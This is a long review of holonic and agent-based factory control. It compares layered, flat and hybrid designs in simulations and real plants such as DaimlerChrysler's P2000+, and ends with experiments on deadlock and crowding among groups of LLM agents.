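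Zambrano Rey, Barbosa and colleagues, and Jimenez and colleagues all tested their own designs. The groups also overlap, since Trentesaux supervised the thesis and co-wrote both regulator papers and the benchmark. Designers usually know how to set up their own remedy well, and they choose what to compare it with. An outside team could use the published orders and disturbances to compare the supervisor and both regulators with a carefully tuned contract net.

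## Simulations comparing flat, layered and mixed control

In Zambrano Rey's experiments, the shuttles had to follow the supervisor's plan. In PROSA and ADACOR, machines or jobs can turn down a supervisor's schedule, though the reasons for refusing differ between the two.

In PROSA, each job's program, called an order holon, decides separately whether to follow the staff holon's advice. Suppose the staff holon's schedule sends a part to lathe 1 at 10:00. If lathe 1 breaks down at 9:50, the order holon looks for another machine. If lathe 1 is working but lathe 2 could finish the part a few seconds sooner, the order holon keeps to the schedule because the gain is too small to justify a change. Either way, the other jobs can keep to their own schedules. In ADACOR, a breakdown changes how a whole group of machines responds to the supervisor, and other rules restore the supervisor's role afterwards.

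### From the supervisor to the machines and back

Leitão and Restivo call the calm condition the stationary state and the period after a disturbance the transient state. When a machine breaks down, the switch works like this:

1. Before the breakdown, the supervisor holon draws up a schedule at regular intervals and proposes it to the jobs and machines. The machines' autonomy factors are low, so they normally accept. If a machine rejects an operation, the supervisor has to reschedule it.
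2. When the machine fails, its own holon runs a diagnosis and tries to recover. If this works, nothing else changes.
3. If it doesn't work, the holon raises its autonomy factor and estimates the recovery time from the type of fault and past cases. It sends its supervisor a warning signal whose strength is proportional to this estimate.
4. As the signal spreads through the levels of supervisors, the machines that receive it raise their own autonomy factors. A stronger signal has a larger effect.
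5. Jobs now auction their operations directly among the machines. The supervisor may go on proposing schedules, but the machines will probably reject them.
6. When the estimated recovery time has passed, the machines check for the signal. If it is still active, they continue for another period of the same length and check again.
7. After the repair, the failed machine's holon stops renewing the signal. Once the signal has faded, the other machines lower their autonomy factors. The supervisor brings its plan into line with their new local schedules, and they accept its proposals again.

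Other unexpected events, inside or outside the factory, can start the same sequence. Leitão (2004) defines a "blocking time" in *An Agile and Adaptive Holonic Architecture for Manufacturing Control*, and the failed machine's holon returns only the jobs scheduled within that time.

The estimate in step 3 determines how soon the supervisor can resume its role. Suppose the holon estimates that a repair will take 60 seconds, but it takes 150. The machines check after 60, 120 and 180 seconds, so they stay in the transient state 30 seconds longer than necessary. With an estimate of 20 seconds, they would leave it after 160. Leitão and Restivo note that short estimates are better for stability, but the repair is then less likely to finish in the expected time.

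They also say that stability depends on the number of holons, the likelihood of disturbances and the recovery times, but they don't prove that the switch settles. *Industry 4.0* (2020), a review of holonic designs, still mentions formal performance proofs as possible future research. Such a proof existed for Kumar and Seidman's supervisors by 1990, though for a much simpler task.

### A test with failing machines

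Leitão compared ADACOR with layered and flat control on an emulated plant, in which small programs imitated the machines. The plant had three lathes, two milling machines, a drill and one transport vehicle. Each run in the main test had 18 orders with 51 operations in total. Under layered control, one supervisor holon scheduled the whole shop. Under flat control, jobs and machines negotiated every assignment without a supervisor. ADACOR had both the supervisor and the switch. All three versions favored short operations.

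The test covered three conditions: no failures, one failing lathe, and two failing lathes. A failing lathe broke down in about one operation out of four, and each breakdown destroyed the part and stopped the lathe for 60 seconds. Leitão ran each combination six times. In the table, lead time is the average number of seconds an order takes, and throughput appears to be in orders per hour. The last measure is how much machine use varied from run to run.

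| Condition | Measure | Layered | Flat | ADACOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | Throughput | 49.4 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| No failures | Lead time | 336 | 387 | 336 |
| No failures | Variation | 0.2 | 42.0 | 0.2 |
| One lathe fails | Throughput | 44.7 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| One lathe fails | Lead time | 365 | 410 | 338 |
| One lathe fails | Variation | 58.6 | 66.9 | 52.9 |
| Two lathes fail | Throughput | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
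| Two lathes fail | Lead time | 364 | 416 | 361 |
| Two lathes fail | Variation | 72.2 | 51.2 | 54.7 |

Without failures, ADACOR and layered control gave identical results, because ADACOR is then layered control. Flat control had 7% lower throughput, and its orders took 15% longer. Its machine use also varied widely between runs, while the supervisor produced nearly the same plan every time.

With two failing lathes, however, layered control was the least predictable of the three, and its throughput was slightly lower than that of flat control. Its lead time was still 13% shorter, so the choice between the two depends on whether short lead times matter more to the factory than throughput and predictability.

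ADACOR had the highest throughput in both failure conditions. One failing lathe would cause roughly three one-minute breakdowns in a run of about 23 minutes, so the supervisor could still plan most of the run. With two failing lathes, ADACOR's lead-time advantage over layered control fell from 27 seconds to less than three. Half of the orders needed a tool that only those two lathes had, so an auction could only move that work from one unreliable machine to the other. This may explain why the switch helped less.

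Leitão also measured how much throughput each version lost compared with its own performance without failures. With two failing lathes, flat control lost 11%, ADACOR 13% and layered control 18%. Flat control did best by this measure partly because its throughput was lower to begin with, and ADACOR still produced more than flat control despite the failures.

The differences between the versions grew with the workload. Leitão varied the number of orders from 6 to 24 and fitted a straight line to the average lead times. With one failing lathe, each extra order added 6.9 seconds to the average lead time under ADACOR, 8.4 under layered control and 12.7 under flat control. Based on these lines, ADACOR's lead time was about 5% shorter than flat control's with 6 orders and 24% shorter with 24.

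The test was easier for the switch than a real plant would be. Every breakdown lasted exactly 60 seconds, so past cases gave a perfect estimate of the next recovery time. The prototype's autonomy factor had only two values, and with a single supervisor the signal had no further levels to cross. The results therefore support a simple on/off switch, but we can learn little from them about the gradual adjustment in Leitão and Restivo's design.

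The plant also limited how much the choice of control method could affect the results. Only one milling machine could cut a pattern that half of the orders required. This cutting alone took 1,107 seconds, so no method could have completed more than about 59 orders per hour. Leitão called the results preliminary because the prototype was immature and the experiments were few.

### Letting jobs change their behavior

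ADACOR's two states also limit the plant to two predefined arrangements. *Behavioural validation of the ADACOR2 Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing System* (Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues, 2015) tested a successor, ADACOR2, in which individual holons can change how they make decisions, in this case by switching between contract-net bidding and potential fields. ADACOR2 can also reorganize which holons work together, but the test did not cover this.

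Barbosa and colleagues simulated each control scheme on the Valenciennes benchmark, 30 times for each set of orders. Without disturbances, layered control, ADACOR and ADACOR2 had the shortest production times. Flat control had the longest, which Barbosa and colleagues attribute to myopia. They then had one machine stop for 60 seconds after every fourth job. ADACOR2 was now the fastest, and ADACOR was faster than layered and flat control.

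Flat control's performance again fell the least from its undisturbed level, and layered control's fell the most. Barbosa and colleagues attribute layered control's loss to the time the superior unit needs to compute a new plan.

The table shows the average time that ADACOR2 saved when the machine kept failing. The paper gives no baseline for these savings, so they could be relative to ADACOR or another scheme.

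| Products | Shuttles | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 letters (BELT, then AIP) | 10 | 91 s |
| 7 letters (BELT, then AIP) | 4 | 23 s |
| 29 letters in three orders | 10 | 15 s |

The benchmark takes at least 395 seconds with four shuttles, so a saving of 23 seconds is at most about 5.5%. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the savings shrank because they had not tuned the parameters for each situation and because a crowded cell leaves fewer options. Zambrano Rey's results for the crowded cell support the second explanation.

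### Rules that matter more than the structure

A comparison of control structures is fair only if each uses good decision rules. *A Distributed Time Stepped Simulation Approach for Analysis and Comparison* (Beşikci, 2006) tried many rules within each structure. The simulated plant, modeled on a laboratory at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, had three cells with two machines each, a storage cell, and one vehicle that could carry four parts. No machines broke down. Parts negotiated with the cells under flat control, while a central controller chose a cell for every operation under layered control.

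Under heavy load, 335 parts entered the plant during a run. The table shows some of the results, all from runs in which vehicles picked up the nearest waiting part. Flow time is the average time a part spends in the plant, in simulated time units.

| Control | Main decision rule | Flow time | Parts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Cells call parts in list order | 16,772 | 173 |
| Flat | Cells call the parts with the highest cost of delay | 2,376 | 332 |
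| Layered | Choose the cell with the earliest expected finish | 14,265 | 209 |
| Layered | Choose the cell with the least work in its input buffer | 6,986 | 288 |
| Layered | Same, but also count parts assigned to the cell | 2,559 | 332 |

Changing the rules altered flow time by a factor of five to seven, while the best flat and layered versions differed by only 7%. The confidence intervals of these two versions overlap, so even that difference may be due to chance. When Beşikci compared versions with similarly sophisticated rules, layered control did better by 8% in one case and 15% in another, again with overlapping intervals. Testing only one pair of rules could have made either structure look better, depending on the pair.

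The last two rows of the table also show that it helps to count parts already on their way to a cell. A cell with an empty input buffer may already have several parts assigned to it, and a controller that ignores them will send even more. Shaw had noticed a similar problem in contract nets. In Beşikci's simulation, even a central controller with access to all the data performed poorly when its rule ignored parts on their way.

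Under flat control, however, rules that required a moderate exchange of data between parts and cells gave better results than rules that required the most. Both structures also deadlocked during long runs, when parts in output buffers were waiting for places in full input buffers elsewhere. In both, the vehicle cleared the deadlock by taking parts to the storage cell. A central view of the plant was therefore not enough to prevent deadlock without a rule designed to do so.

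### Where a hierarchy helps

In *Hierarchy in distributed shop floor control* (2000), Bongaerts, Monostori and colleagues argue that hierarchy is one of the key contributions of holonic manufacturing, even though engineers had turned to holons partly to escape rigid layers. In a holonic hierarchy, engineers can change which units make which decisions to suit the plant's needs.

Leitão's results fit this argument. The supervisor's plan coordinated the whole shop and made its performance almost perfectly repeatable, but only while the machines worked as planned. After a failure, the machines either follow an obsolete plan or wait for a new one.

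How often this happens depends on the interval between disturbances and the time needed for replanning. If a machine fails once an hour and replanning takes ten seconds, the schedule is out of date 0.3% of the time. If failures come every ten minutes and replanning takes five minutes, it is out of date half of the time. A hierarchy is therefore most useful where disturbances are rare or replanning is quick. Where neither is true, local decisions may be better even if they are short-sighted.

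Bongaerts and colleagues also propose using invariants to work out which decisions a unit needs to keep. In computer science, an invariant is a condition that stays true whatever else happens. For example, a machine's controller can guarantee that its input buffer will never overflow only if it can refuse any part that another unit tries to send. The controller must therefore keep that decision, but a supervisor can decide the order in which parts arrive. A designer can then give a supervisor a great deal of authority without letting it break the guarantees that local units provide.

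### Forecasts instead of commands

Local units can also get a wider view without a supervisor by forecasting the load on the machines. Valckenaers, Van Brussel and colleagues (2002), in *Multi-Agent Manufacturing Control Using Stigmergy*, took the idea from social insects. Ants can coordinate through scent trails without any ant directing the others, an example of what biologists call stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The researchers wanted useful behavior of the whole system to emerge while each software agent stayed simple, so that an agent could keep working unchanged when the factory changed.

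In PROSA, a job's program can reserve machines by sending out scouts, small software agents that follow possible routes through a model of the plant. At each machine on a route, a scout asks when the machine could do the job and how long it would take. The program compares the answers and sends another agent along the best route to tell the machines it intends to use them. Each machine adds the job to its expected load, so its answers to later scouts take the job into account. These announcements expire unless the program renews them.

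The result is a load forecast made without a central unit. *Cooperative control in production and logistics* (Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues, 2015) includes a case study in which a PROSA-based system of this kind makes short-term forecasts in additive manufacturing, which builds objects layer by layer. Forecasts also overcome the problem in Beşikci's simulation, because a machine's answer includes jobs that have not arrived yet.

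But forecasts alone don't remove every kind of myopia. In the earlier example with two jobs and two machines, suppose job 1 announces that it will use machine 1. Job 2's scouts report that it could finish at minute 8 on machine 1 or at minute 20 on machine 2, so it joins the queue at machine 1. Job 1 has no reason to move, since moving would make it finish a minute later. The last job therefore finishes at minute 8 instead of minute 5, even though both forecasts are exact.

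A staff holon with information about both jobs could suggest the better plan. Job 1's program would then have to accept a slightly later finish to benefit job 2, which PROSA's rule for following advice allows. Scouts and advice can therefore complement each other, because scouts keep the forecasts current and the staff holon can find exchanges that no single job would choose.

Forecasts can also send many jobs to the same machine if the jobs all learn that it will be free before any of them has announced an intention to use it. Prompt announcements reduce this risk. So does letting a job change its route only for a substantial gain, which also limits nervousness. The comparisons by Leitão, Barbosa and colleagues, and Beşikci did not include scouts, so they don't show how much forecasting would have improved flat control.

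### Breakdowns, rush orders and the problem of pooling

The rankings from the three comparisons look fairly consistent for breakdowns but not for calm periods:

| Condition | Leitão | Barbosa and colleagues | Beşikci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Layered and ADACOR ahead of flat | Layered, ADACOR and ADACOR2 ahead of flat | Depends on the decision rules |
| Breakdowns | ADACOR best | ADACOR2 best, then ADACOR | Not tested |
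| Rush order | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The gap in the last row matters because rush orders are a classic argument for flat control. *An experimental benchmarking of two multiagent systems for production scheduling and control* (Cavalieri, Garetti and colleagues, 2000) simulated urgent orders, calm conditions and machine failures, but both of the systems it compared were flat. The two systems differed in how they divided decisions between physical units and units that only handle information, so the experiment can't show whether a supervisor would have helped.

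It is also unclear whether ADACOR's switch would be a good response to a rush order. A breakdown removes capacity in one place, and nearby machines can often take over the work, but a rush order competes with jobs throughout the plant. Someone has to decide which of those jobs can wait, and a unit with a wider view may be most useful then.

Combining the results into one estimate would be misleading because the studies define layered control differently and use different measures. Leitão's layered version was the ADACOR prototype with the machines' autonomy switched off, while Beşikci's had separate central and cell controllers. Leitão emphasized lead time and throughput, Barbosa and colleagues the time to finish all products, and Beşikci flow time and lateness. Even within Leitão's test, layered control was better than flat control by one measure and slightly worse by another when two lathes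 failed.

The quality of the central scheduler matters too. Leitão used a simple algorithm that produced schedules quickly. A more powerful one might have increased the advantage of layered control in calm periods, but if it took longer to run, it might also have slowed recovery from breakdowns.

Researchers have tried to make such tests more comparable. Leitão followed a framework that Cavalieri and others published in 1999, which requires a description of the production system, the scenarios and the performance measures. This makes a test easier to repeat, but different groups can still use different plants. Barbosa and colleagues used the Valenciennes cell instead of Leitão's plant, so their savings can't be compared directly with his, although he worked on both studies. *Proposition of an implementation framework enabling benchmarking of Holonic Manufacturing Systems* (2019) describes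 evaluation as difficult because researchers have to observe how a control system responds over time to predefined scenarios. It also calls evaluation a prerequisite for acceptance by industry.

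## Reports from working factories and surveys of adoption

Few companies have let machines bid for work on real equipment and published the results. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler did so in production. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, tried two related systems but did not give the agents control of a working plant.

### Bidding for trucks at General Motors

Changing colors in a paint booth wastes time and paint because the equipment needs cleaning. At a General Motors truck plant, Morley and Schelberg had the booths bid for incoming vehicles. According to Kevin Kelly's popular account, *Embrace the Swarm*, if a booth is already painting red and a vehicle due to be red comes down the line, the booth's program bids for it. The programs are very simple. They connect to a server, but no central program draws up the schedule.

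Suppose one booth is loaded with red paint and another with white. Eight trucks arrive in the order red, white, white, red, red, white, red, white. If the booths take turns, they change color four times in total. If each booth takes only the trucks that match its paint, neither has to change. But if 20 red trucks then arrive in a row, matching by color alone would send them all to one booth while the other stood idle. A good bid therefore has to weigh a color change against the length of the queue. Kumar's clearing policies involve the same trade-off between set-ups and waiting parts.

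Kelly puts the saving at $1.5 million a year and says the booths used less paint and the line moved faster. He gives no baseline or observation period for this figure, describes no misbehavior, and doesn't say how long the system stayed in use.

Cicirello and Smith (2001), in *Wasp-like Agents for Distributed Factory Coordination*, compared their agents on the paint-booth problem with a bidding system that had already succeeded in practice. Their agents imitate the way wasps divide tasks, so that each machine's readiness to accept a type of job adapts to the jobs that arrive. In simulation, these agents outperformed the earlier system in several respects. A simple bidding rule can evidently save money in a real plant even when a better rule is available.

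### Cylinder heads at DaimlerChrysler

The factory trial with the fullest published description is Production 2000+ (P2000+), which a consortium led by DaimlerChrysler developed to mass-produce car parts. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) explains the P2000+ bidding rules and proves some of their properties. The first installation made cylinder heads in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim, as a bypass to an existing line.

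At least two machines could perform every step. Three conveyors ran past them, one forward, one backward and one into the machines. A pallet could therefore pass a broken machine, or circle until there was room at a busy one. The bidding worked like this:

1. When a workpiece enters the system or leaves a machine, its program invites bids for the operations due next.
2. Each machine that can do the first of these operations checks its "virtual buffer". This is the number of workpieces that have chosen the machine and are still waiting for it, plus the finished ones that have not yet found a next machine.
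3. If the number is below a set limit, the machine bids. The bid contains the number and a list of the operations the machine could do in one visit.
4. The workpiece's program chooses the machine with the smallest virtual buffer. If there is a tie, the machine that can do more of the operations wins.

This rule avoids the mistake that ruined some of Beşikci's simulated schedules, because the buffer includes workpieces that are still on their way to the machine. The buffer also includes finished workpieces, so if they can't move on, it fills up and the machine stops bidding. The machines that feed it then fill up too, and so on back to the loading station, which has to admit fewer workpieces. Bussmann and Schild wanted the line to slow down before the conveyors were full, because a traffic jam can persist long after its cause has gone.

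With these rules alone, the line could still deadlock. Suppose two machines are each at their limit of three workpieces, and each has finished a workpiece that only the other can process next. Neither machine would bid, so neither workpiece could leave.

To prevent this, Bussmann and Schild defined a main direction of flow that never forms a circle. They also had full machines bid, but with a warning attached. A workpiece's program may accept such a bid only if the work has to go backward and every machine that could do it is full. The chosen machine must then take the workpiece, even though this puts it over its limit. If the main flow runs from machine 1 to machine 2, the example continues as follows:

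| Event | Workpieces at machine 1 | Workpieces at machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines are full | 3 | 3 |
| Machine 1 has to take the workpiece going backward | 4 | 2 |
| Machine 2 has room and takes the one going forward | 3 | 3 |

The total stays at six throughout. Bussmann and Schild proved that under these rules machines can never wait for each other in a circle. They also proved that the total never exceeds the combined limits, provided that work can enter each loop in the flow at only one machine. A machine can temporarily exceed its own limit because the extra pallets can keep circling on the conveyors. In Bongaerts and colleagues' terms, the rules replace a local invariant, each machine's buffer limit, with one for the whole group.

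The auction rules don't guarantee that every workpiece eventually gets a machine. Bussmann and Schild considered two additions that would. Workpieces could have budgets and pay each other for priority, which would require a central board showing all the bids. Alternatively, each machine could keep a waiting list, with no need for a central board. They handled the conveyors similarly, raising a pallet's priority by one whenever a switch can't send it directly toward its goal. Switches serve the highest priority first. Without this rule, a pallet might circle forever (a livelock).

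Bussmann and Schild simulated 36 machines with real cycle times and breakdown patterns. Over 63 hours, the simulated line made 70.54 workpieces per hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. DaimlerChrysler's existing lines reached at most 75% of their maximum.

Bidding does not explain all of this difference, because P2000+ also had interchangeable machines and a route around each one, which would have helped under almost any control scheme. Bussmann and Schild do not report a run of the same layout under a central scheduler, which could have separated the effect of the bidding from that of the layout.

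DaimlerChrysler installed the line in 1999. In performance tests, its throughput nearly reached the level the simulation had predicted, although Bussmann and Schild give no figures for the plant itself. They also record no misbehavior there. The company later moved the equipment to another site, added two machines, and made cylinder heads there for five years, until the end of that product's life.

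DaimlerChrysler never installed a second P2000+ line. The technology had worked, but the company would have had to pay upfront for flexibility that it might never use, since a line rarely makes more than two or three major variants of a product at the same time. For that few variants, gantry loaders, which carry parts between machines from overhead, brought comparable productivity gains and cost less. Nearly all the manufacturing systems that DaimlerChrysler installed in the following years used them.

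### A steel mill and a ship's cooling system

Rockwell's first industrial agent project was at a mill that made steel rods. The mill reheated the steel, rolled it to size and cooled it along a set temperature curve in a series of cooling boxes. Most recipes needed only some of the boxes, but the operators' recipes specified which ones to use. If one of those was broken, the operators wouldn't run the recipe, even when the working boxes could have cooled the steel as required.

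*Holonic and Agent-Based Control* (Hall, Staron and Vrba, 2005) describes how Rockwell gave each cooling box a program that tracked the box's water flow, estimated how much cooling it could provide, and bid for part of the work. The boxes bid as they would in flat control, but a central program tested the bids in an accurate simulation of the cooling process and called for new ones until it had a suitable combination.

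The system only recommended a combination to the operator, much as a staff holon would. Rockwell thought direct control was too risky because a mistake could have injured people or damaged the mill. The system did very well in all the tests, but releasing it for production would have required testing every recipe with every possible subset of boxes. Ten boxes, for example, would require 1,023 tests per recipe. Hall and colleagues give no figure for the gain and describe no failures.

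A later system at Mercedes also advised people. *ProVis.Agent*, by Jacke, Sauer and Sutschet, describes an agent-based extension of the software that monitored and controlled the body, paint and assembly shops at the Bremen plant. According to Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production*, the system works out what the control-room staff need to do to meet the output target. It might suggest postponing a break or changing the order of the vehicles.

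Rockwell's other project was for the US Navy, which wanted a chilled-water system that would keep running after a missile strike or explosion. The test system had two cooling plants and 16 pieces of equipment to cool, 14 of them vital. Agents had to find routes for the water through whatever pipes and valves still worked, and no single failure was allowed to stop the whole system. Hall and colleagues describe three attempts:

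- In the first, one agent received the state of every valve and chose all the routes. This worked, but everything depended on that agent.
- In the second, several agents each ran part of the algorithm. The single point of failure was gone, but the agents exchanged so many messages that finding a route could take a very long time.
- In the third, the engineers worked out the least information that a single valve needs to decide whether to open. They gave every valve the same few rules, and did the same for the chillers and the loads.

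The third design was simpler than the others and easy to enlarge, since a bigger system only needed more copies of the same agents. But the engineers had to find the rules by trial and error. They loaded a set into a tabletop model, watched what the whole system did and changed the rules. The model kept leaking and clogging, so they built a software simulation with 68 agents, in which they could also break components on purpose. Hall and colleagues estimate that building a simulation takes at least as much work as building the control system.

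Rockwell demonstrated the finished system on the Navy's land-based scale model, with agents in 23 controllers. The demonstration tested the equipment realistically, but it couldn't show how the agents would behave over years at sea. The slow second design is the clearest failure of decentralized control in any of these cases, and it was found before anyone depended on the system.

### Parunak's advice to designers

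Parunak's *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net*, first published in 1987, describes a control system that divides factory tasks through a negotiation protocol like the contract net. The system was still being built and had not yet run in production, so the "experience" in the title is that of its designers.

A decade later, in *Go to the Ant*, Parunak gave more general advice that explains some of what happened at General Motors and Rockwell. He advised designers to resist letting one agent control everything, because such an agent has the usual weaknesses of central control and programmers tend to keep adding functions to it. Paint booths all do the same work, for example, so a designer may be tempted to write one "paint agent" for all of them. Parunak would give each booth its own agent. If the plant has only one booth, however, that booth has no competitors, and its program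 tends to end up making decisions for the whole plant.

Parunak also recommends limiting how much information each agent receives. In CASCADE, a conveyor control system that Parunak and others described in 1987, each stretch of conveyor tries to keep the number of parts of each type between two limits. It requests parts from neighboring stretches when it has too few and passes some to a randomly chosen neighbor when it has too many. A neighbor's chance of being chosen rises each time it requests a part and falls each time it receives one. Old requests therefore lose their influence without separate clean-up, much as PROSA's reservations lapse. Each stretch communicates only with its neighbors, and routing needs no map of the whole conveyor.

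More information can make decisions worse. Parunak cites a predator-prey simulation in which agents performed better as their sensor range increased, but only up to a point.

The hardest part of this advice for a factory to follow is accepting waste. An ant colony finds food in unexpected places by sending out many scouts and losing some of them. Parunak wants managers likewise to accept more risk and keep more spare resources, since a system with nothing to spare is liable to fail when conditions change. But spare machines are expensive, and a steel mill can't let its agents learn by ruining batches or injuring the crew.

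### Why the record contains so few failures

The published cases probably make flat control look more reliable than it was. In *Holonic and multi-agent systems in industry*, a summary of a 2001 workshop, Brennan explains that outsiders find it hard to experiment on real plants because the designs are often proprietary and an experiment can stop production or endanger people and equipment. Brennan therefore recommends simulated benchmarks based on real plants. These are easier to share, but they leave out whatever their designers failed to anticipate.

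People with access to the plants usually have a stake in the result. Bussmann and Schild worked for DaimlerChrysler, and Hall and colleagues worked for a company that was trying to sell agent-based control. A prototype that failed in its first month would have been embarrassing to write up and of little use in marketing. Even the two unsuccessful Navy designs were published as steps toward a third that worked. Trade coverage is even less reliable. Manufacturing Management called ProVis.Agent the world's first agent-based production control system, although P2000+ was already making cylinder heads in 1999.

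A single plant also provides little evidence about rare failures, even if its owners report honestly. Suppose that P2000+ had no serious coordination failure in its five years at the second site. If such failures occur at random at a steady rate, that record is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 per year, or one every 20 months, at the usual 95% confidence level. The actual evidence is weaker, because a failure could have happened without being published.

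The case is still strong evidence that an auction can run a real production line for years. A simulation could not have shown this, because it leaves out much of what goes wrong in a plant.

### Cost, skills and fear of the unexpected

Observers have described adoption as slow since the first systems appeared. At the workshop that Brennan summarizes, Paul Rogers noted that researchers had developed many agent-based systems but had proven few of them in real industrial environments. Hall and colleagues reported in 2005 that relatively few customers had shown real interest. De Boer (2016), in *Application of agent technology in manufacturing control*, a literature survey at Delft University of Technology, still found adoption lagging. The survey's chapter on applications covers five systems, including P2000+, ProVis and a washing-machine line. These accounts are impressions from people in the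 field and don't measure what share of the systems stayed in use.

One common explanation is that companies feared emergent behavior, and Hall and colleagues give it some support. They knew of no formal procedure for turning a plant's requirements into rules for individual agents, or for predicting from those rules what the whole system would do, so nobody could guarantee that it would work as intended. This uncertainty kept the agents at the steel mill in an advisory role.

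DaimlerChrysler's decision is hard to explain this way. The company had a proof that its auction could not deadlock, a limit on the total load, and a line that had worked in daily production. It probably had less reason than most manufacturers to fear unexpected behavior, but it still chose the cheaper gantry loaders. De Boer also gives more weight to other reasons for slow adoption. Manufacturers were waiting for the technology to mature, were reluctant to change, and were not always able or willing to invest. Those waiting for the technology to mature may have partly feared unpredictable behavior, but they could just as well have been waiting for better tools or standard products.

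Agents are useful only if they have something to decide, so a plant needs spare machines or alternative routes before it can benefit from them. Hall and colleagues suggest that this is why information technology companies, which need little extra equipment, adopted agents much faster. The difference in risk could also explain the faster adoption, because a company can usually restart a faulty program, while a faulty decision in a rolling mill may injure someone.

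A lack of skills was another obstacle to adoption. According to Hall and colleagues, engineering courses mostly teach algorithms that run from start to finish on one computer, and few engineers learn to design rules for many interacting units. Rockwell wrote the part of its agents that controls the equipment in ladder logic, a language that most factory technicians already used, so routine maintenance needed little retraining. Changing how the agents behaved together still required a specialist, and a plant would need access to one for the life of the control system, which is expected to be more than ten years.

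Cost and unpredictability are also hard to separate, because a company that can't predict what its agents will do has to pay for simulations and tests. At the steel mill, the number of tests alone was an obstacle to production use. For P2000+, the main expense was the flexible equipment, which would have been costly even with predictable agents. Unpredictability therefore seems to have limited how much authority companies gave to agents, while the price of flexible equipment better explains why P2000+ had no successor despite its success.

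This conclusion rests mostly on companies that were willing to try agent-based control. Companies most worried about emergent behavior would have refused a trial and left no case to report. Interviews with plant managers who rejected it would be better evidence of how much that worry mattered than the impressions of engineers who were trying to sell it.

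## Controlled experiments in which AI agents reproduce the failures

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a working factory. LLM agents are easier to study, because a researcher can put copies of the same agent into the same situation dozens of times and change one condition at a time. In several experiments from 2026, agents deadlocked, crowded onto one server, used up a shared supply and obstructed each other's work. Some of these failures have the same causes as in factories. Others occur because copies of one model tend to make nearly identical choices when they have the same information, a cause that mattered less in factories.

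### Deadlock at the dining table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests LLM agents on the dining philosophers problem, which computer scientists have used to illustrate deadlock since the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with five forks, one between each pair of neighbors, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. At every step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An agent with two forks eats and then puts both back.

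The group deadlocks when every fork is held and no agent has two. This can happen in a single step if all five agents take their left fork. The benchmark also counts a run as a deadlock if the agents have not eaten a target number of meals within 30 steps. The standard prompt describes deadlock and tells the agents to avoid it.

The table shows how often groups deadlocked without exchanging messages, in 20 or 30 runs per setting.

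| Model | All agents move at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all agents moved at once, every model deadlocked more often than a program that moved at random. For GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance, but the other four were clearly worse. Random movers seldom all reach in the same direction, and they sometimes put a fork down for no reason. A high deadlock rate doesn't always mean low output. Grok's groups deadlocked often but ate nearly as many meals per step as GPT-5.2's (0.44 against 0.45).

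Turn-taking helps because the second agent can see what the first has taken. Three of the five models never deadlocked when their agents took turns. Claude's agents waited too often, on about 36% of their moves compared with 11% for Gemini's. In the failed runs, they alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't get, and none of them put a fork down before time ran out. This is closer to a livelock than to a deadlock, and Grok's agents showed a milder form of it.

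Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most, with all agents moving at once.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbors' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
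| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages made no real difference. If five similar agents announce the same plan, they all learn of the clash at the same time and may all change the plan in the same way. Three rounds gave the agents time to settle on different roles, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting the agents remember the last few steps had no detectable effect. A shorter prompt that explained the rules but set no goal led to deadlock in every run.

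The fixed order is related to the numbering method that Coffman and colleagues described in 1971. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left. Agents 0 and 1 then compete for the same first fork, as do agents 2 and 3, and the loser in each pair holds no fork, so it doesn't block anyone else. With five agents, this order produced the most meals of any remedy but shared them less evenly than three rounds of messages did.

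The order appeared only in the prompt, and nothing forced the agents to obey it. Gemini's agents had no deadlock in 20 runs, which is consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. A program that refuses out-of-order moves, like the guard in *OpenRing*, would enforce the order even if the agents disobeyed it.

Adding more agents does not always prevent deadlock. The benchmark counts a deadlock only when the whole table is stuck, so at a table of ten, all ten agents have to fall into the bad pattern, instead of five at the smaller table. But in a factory, two parts can block each other no matter how many others are moving.

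As in a factory deadlock, each agent holds one thing while waiting for another. These deadlocks are easier to escape, since an agent can put a fork down at any time, while a half-machined part can't be moved unless there is somewhere to put it. The agents also get into deadlock in a new way. In a cell with two machines, deadlock depends on which parts happen to arrive, but similar agents can create one by all making the same reasonable move. The models in this test date from 2025, and most of the remedies were tested on only one of them, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

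### Copies that choose the same server

Newer models still make the same choice at the same time. In October 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested five recently released models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. When a server received more requests than it could process, a lottery determined which ones it accepted, and the other agents had to try again.

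In one test, 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A, which accepted six jobs. The other ten all switched to server B, which accepted two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. The same sequence occurred in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

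This is the same oscillation as with the two ovens. With agents this uniform, a delay of one round was enough to cause it.

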